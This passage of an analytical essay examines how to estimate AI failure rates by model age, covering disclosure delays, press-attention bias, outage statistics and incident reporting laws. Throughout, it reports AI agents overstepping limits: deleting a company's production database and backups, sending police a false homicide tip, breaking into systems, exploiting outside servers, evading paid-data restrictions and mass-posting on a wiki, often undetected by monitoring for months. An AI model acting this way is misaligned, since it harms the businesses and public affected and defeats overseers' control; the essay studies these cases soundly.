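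| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | Took unauthorized actions online during a test, from July 26 | About 17 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Deleted a company's database, late April 2026 | About 11 weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | Sent police a false tip, July 18, 2026 | 276 days |

The case from late April happened at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. An agent running on Opus 4.6 deleted the company's main database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The GPT-5.6 Sol case comes from tests run by the UK AI Security Institute. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions to another model, Claude Mythos 5.

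Three of the five failures after release came within three weeks, which looks like infant mortality, but these six cases only illustrate the calculation and can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They were hand-picked to cover a range of ages, and they leave out every version that ran for months without a recorded incident. Three of the six happened in tests, where the model's safeguards and tasks may have differed from those customers get.

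The false police tip shows why a late failure needn't mean wear. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for nine months, but Anthropic was using it for the unusual task of making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description.

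According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told its Claude model not to create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model might well have sent a false tip on its first day if given the same task.

### Failures that surface months later

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't find the false tip in its test logs until September 28, 72 days after the event. Anthropic disclosed the tip 11 days later, in a report that also described Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. The police, who had filed the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable.

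Anthropic then turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behavior. Cases like this should therefore become rarer for a while, even if the models haven't changed, because they can't reach the live internet during these evaluations.

The break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 took even longer to discover. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. The scan missed a batch of transcripts, and the January break-in was discovered only in August, when Anthropic was preparing material for outside investigators.

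These searches don't give a failure rate for a released model. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in the 481 million that Anthropic eventually scanned is one in 120 million. The second figure is about 2,600 times lower, mostly because the larger search presumably included many sessions in which this kind of break-in could hardly have happened.

OpenAI's disclosures have a similar delay. Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, but took months to discover or disclose them.

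Much of the timing of these disclosures followed a change in OpenAI's policy. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that the company published six cases under a new framework on September 16. It published the other four a month later.

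The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal happened in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Dating the breach by its disclosure would make the model involved seem about three months older than it was when the breach happened.

A chart of OpenAI's cases by publication date would show a surge in September and October, while a chart by event date would show a peak in May and June and then a fall. The fall could be real, but if cases typically take three months to surface, most of those from after mid-July would not have surfaced by mid-October. The shape also depends on which cases were chosen, because OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes by late September, according to an Axios report that Parekh quotes in *AI* (2026).

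How much a company publishes can also make one model look worse than another. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. Claude Mythos Preview accounts for 13 of those, Opus 4.7 for 7 and Opus 4.6 for 1. The newer models may have misbehaved more, or Anthropic may have tested them harder or described more of what it found.

### Press attention and growing use

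As with jailbreaks, recorded incidents can fall after launch simply because the product is no longer news, while growth in use can hide a real improvement. Imagine two chatbots, each six months old:

| | Chatbot A, month 1 | Chatbot A, month 6 | Chatbot B, month 1 | Chatbot B, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 8 million |
| Serious failures per million tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
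| Serious failures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share that reach the press | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

A reader who saw only the last row would wrongly recommend Chatbot A over Chatbot B. In that row, Chatbot A appears to have strong infant mortality, although it is no more reliable than at launch. Each task given to Chatbot B is now a quarter as likely to fail, even though the chatbot appears to be getting worse.

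Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. These counts reflect large increases over that period in both how many people used AI and how many journalists wrote about it.

The OECD tries to adjust for attention by showing incidents as a share of all AI news. It reports that this share has fallen, even though incidents seem to get more coverage. But the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, so it can't be used as a rate of incidents per task. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also measures attention, because it sorts themes by whether their share of coverage is rising, intermittent or declining.

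The AI Incident Database could help measure the launch effect, because it counts the press reports for each incident. Researchers could compare coverage of similarly severe failures at different times after a model's release. If deleting a database got ten articles in a model's first month but a similar deletion got two in its eighth, editors would probably be missing many of the later cases. Researchers would need to match cases carefully, since some events attract attention for other reasons. A school shooting in British Columbia whose suspect had used ChatGPT has 45 reports, while two cases of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting people's data have 4 each.

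### Service outages

Outages are easier to date than most incidents. AI companies run public status pages that give the time when a problem began and when the company fixed it, whether or not a journalist noticed. Two measurements matter most, the time between failures and the time to repair. Together they give the share of time a service is working:

availability = average working time between failures / (average working time between failures + average repair time)

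A service that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes 1 hour to repair is available 99% of the time, the same as one that runs for 300 hours between failures and takes 3 hours to repair.

Xiaoyu Chu, Sacheendra Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied such records for eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*. (This is a different group from the Chu and colleagues who ran the jailbreak tests.) ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. As the formula shows, that alone doesn't settle which had more total downtime.

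The failures also followed strong weekly and monthly cycles. The weekly cycle probably reflects how many people are using the service or when engineers make changes, since a model's age can't cause a pattern that repeats every week.

These cycles make it harder to identify outages caused by launches. Companies tend to launch on working days, so if outages are also more common then, the two days after a launch would have more outages than an average two days even if the launch did no harm. Comparing the full week after each launch with the full week before it avoids this problem.

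If a service averages 10 outages a month and each launch raises the rate by 50% for a week, the comparison would need about 17 launches for the increase to be statistically significant. It would need more if outages came in clusters.

A single outage soon after a launch is poor evidence of an infant mortality curve. OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) describes a worldwide failure on June 23, 2026, two weeks after Claude Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was still in force, so demand for the new model was probably not the cause.

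A clear rise in outages after launches could mean that many curious users had overloaded the servers, so it would not show that new models give worse answers. Status pages also list only problems that the company notices and admits, and a model that confidently gives wrong answers may not count as an outage.

### What a duty to report could add

When disclosure is voluntary, companies decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI said it had seen the wiki episode as similar to cases it had already shared, and that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misbehavior in training, testing and use (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). A law that required companies to report incidents and defined the term would make their records more comparable.

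The definition would have to be broad, though, because a law limited to deaths and disasters would produce too few reports to draw a curve by age. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover OpenAI's recent cases.

Reporting deadlines would shorten only part of the delay. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Anthropic disclosed the false police tip 11 days after finding it, so a similar rule would have made little difference. The other 72 days passed before anyone at the company knew about the tip. Shortening that period would take better monitoring or a duty to search the logs regularly.

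Mandatory reports could also explain causes better. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to report the chain of events and analyze the root cause. This information could help distinguish a fault introduced by an update from one that had existed since launch but only mattered once somebody tried a new task.

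None of this would produce a failure rate without usage figures. Pan and colleagues want registries to publish how many systems are in service and how many hours or tool calls they handle. A monthly count of tasks for each version, including versions with no incidents, would serve the same purpose as the mileage in California's driverless-car records. Companies may consider those counts commercially sensitive, but a regulator could keep them private and publish only incidents per million tasks for each month since release.
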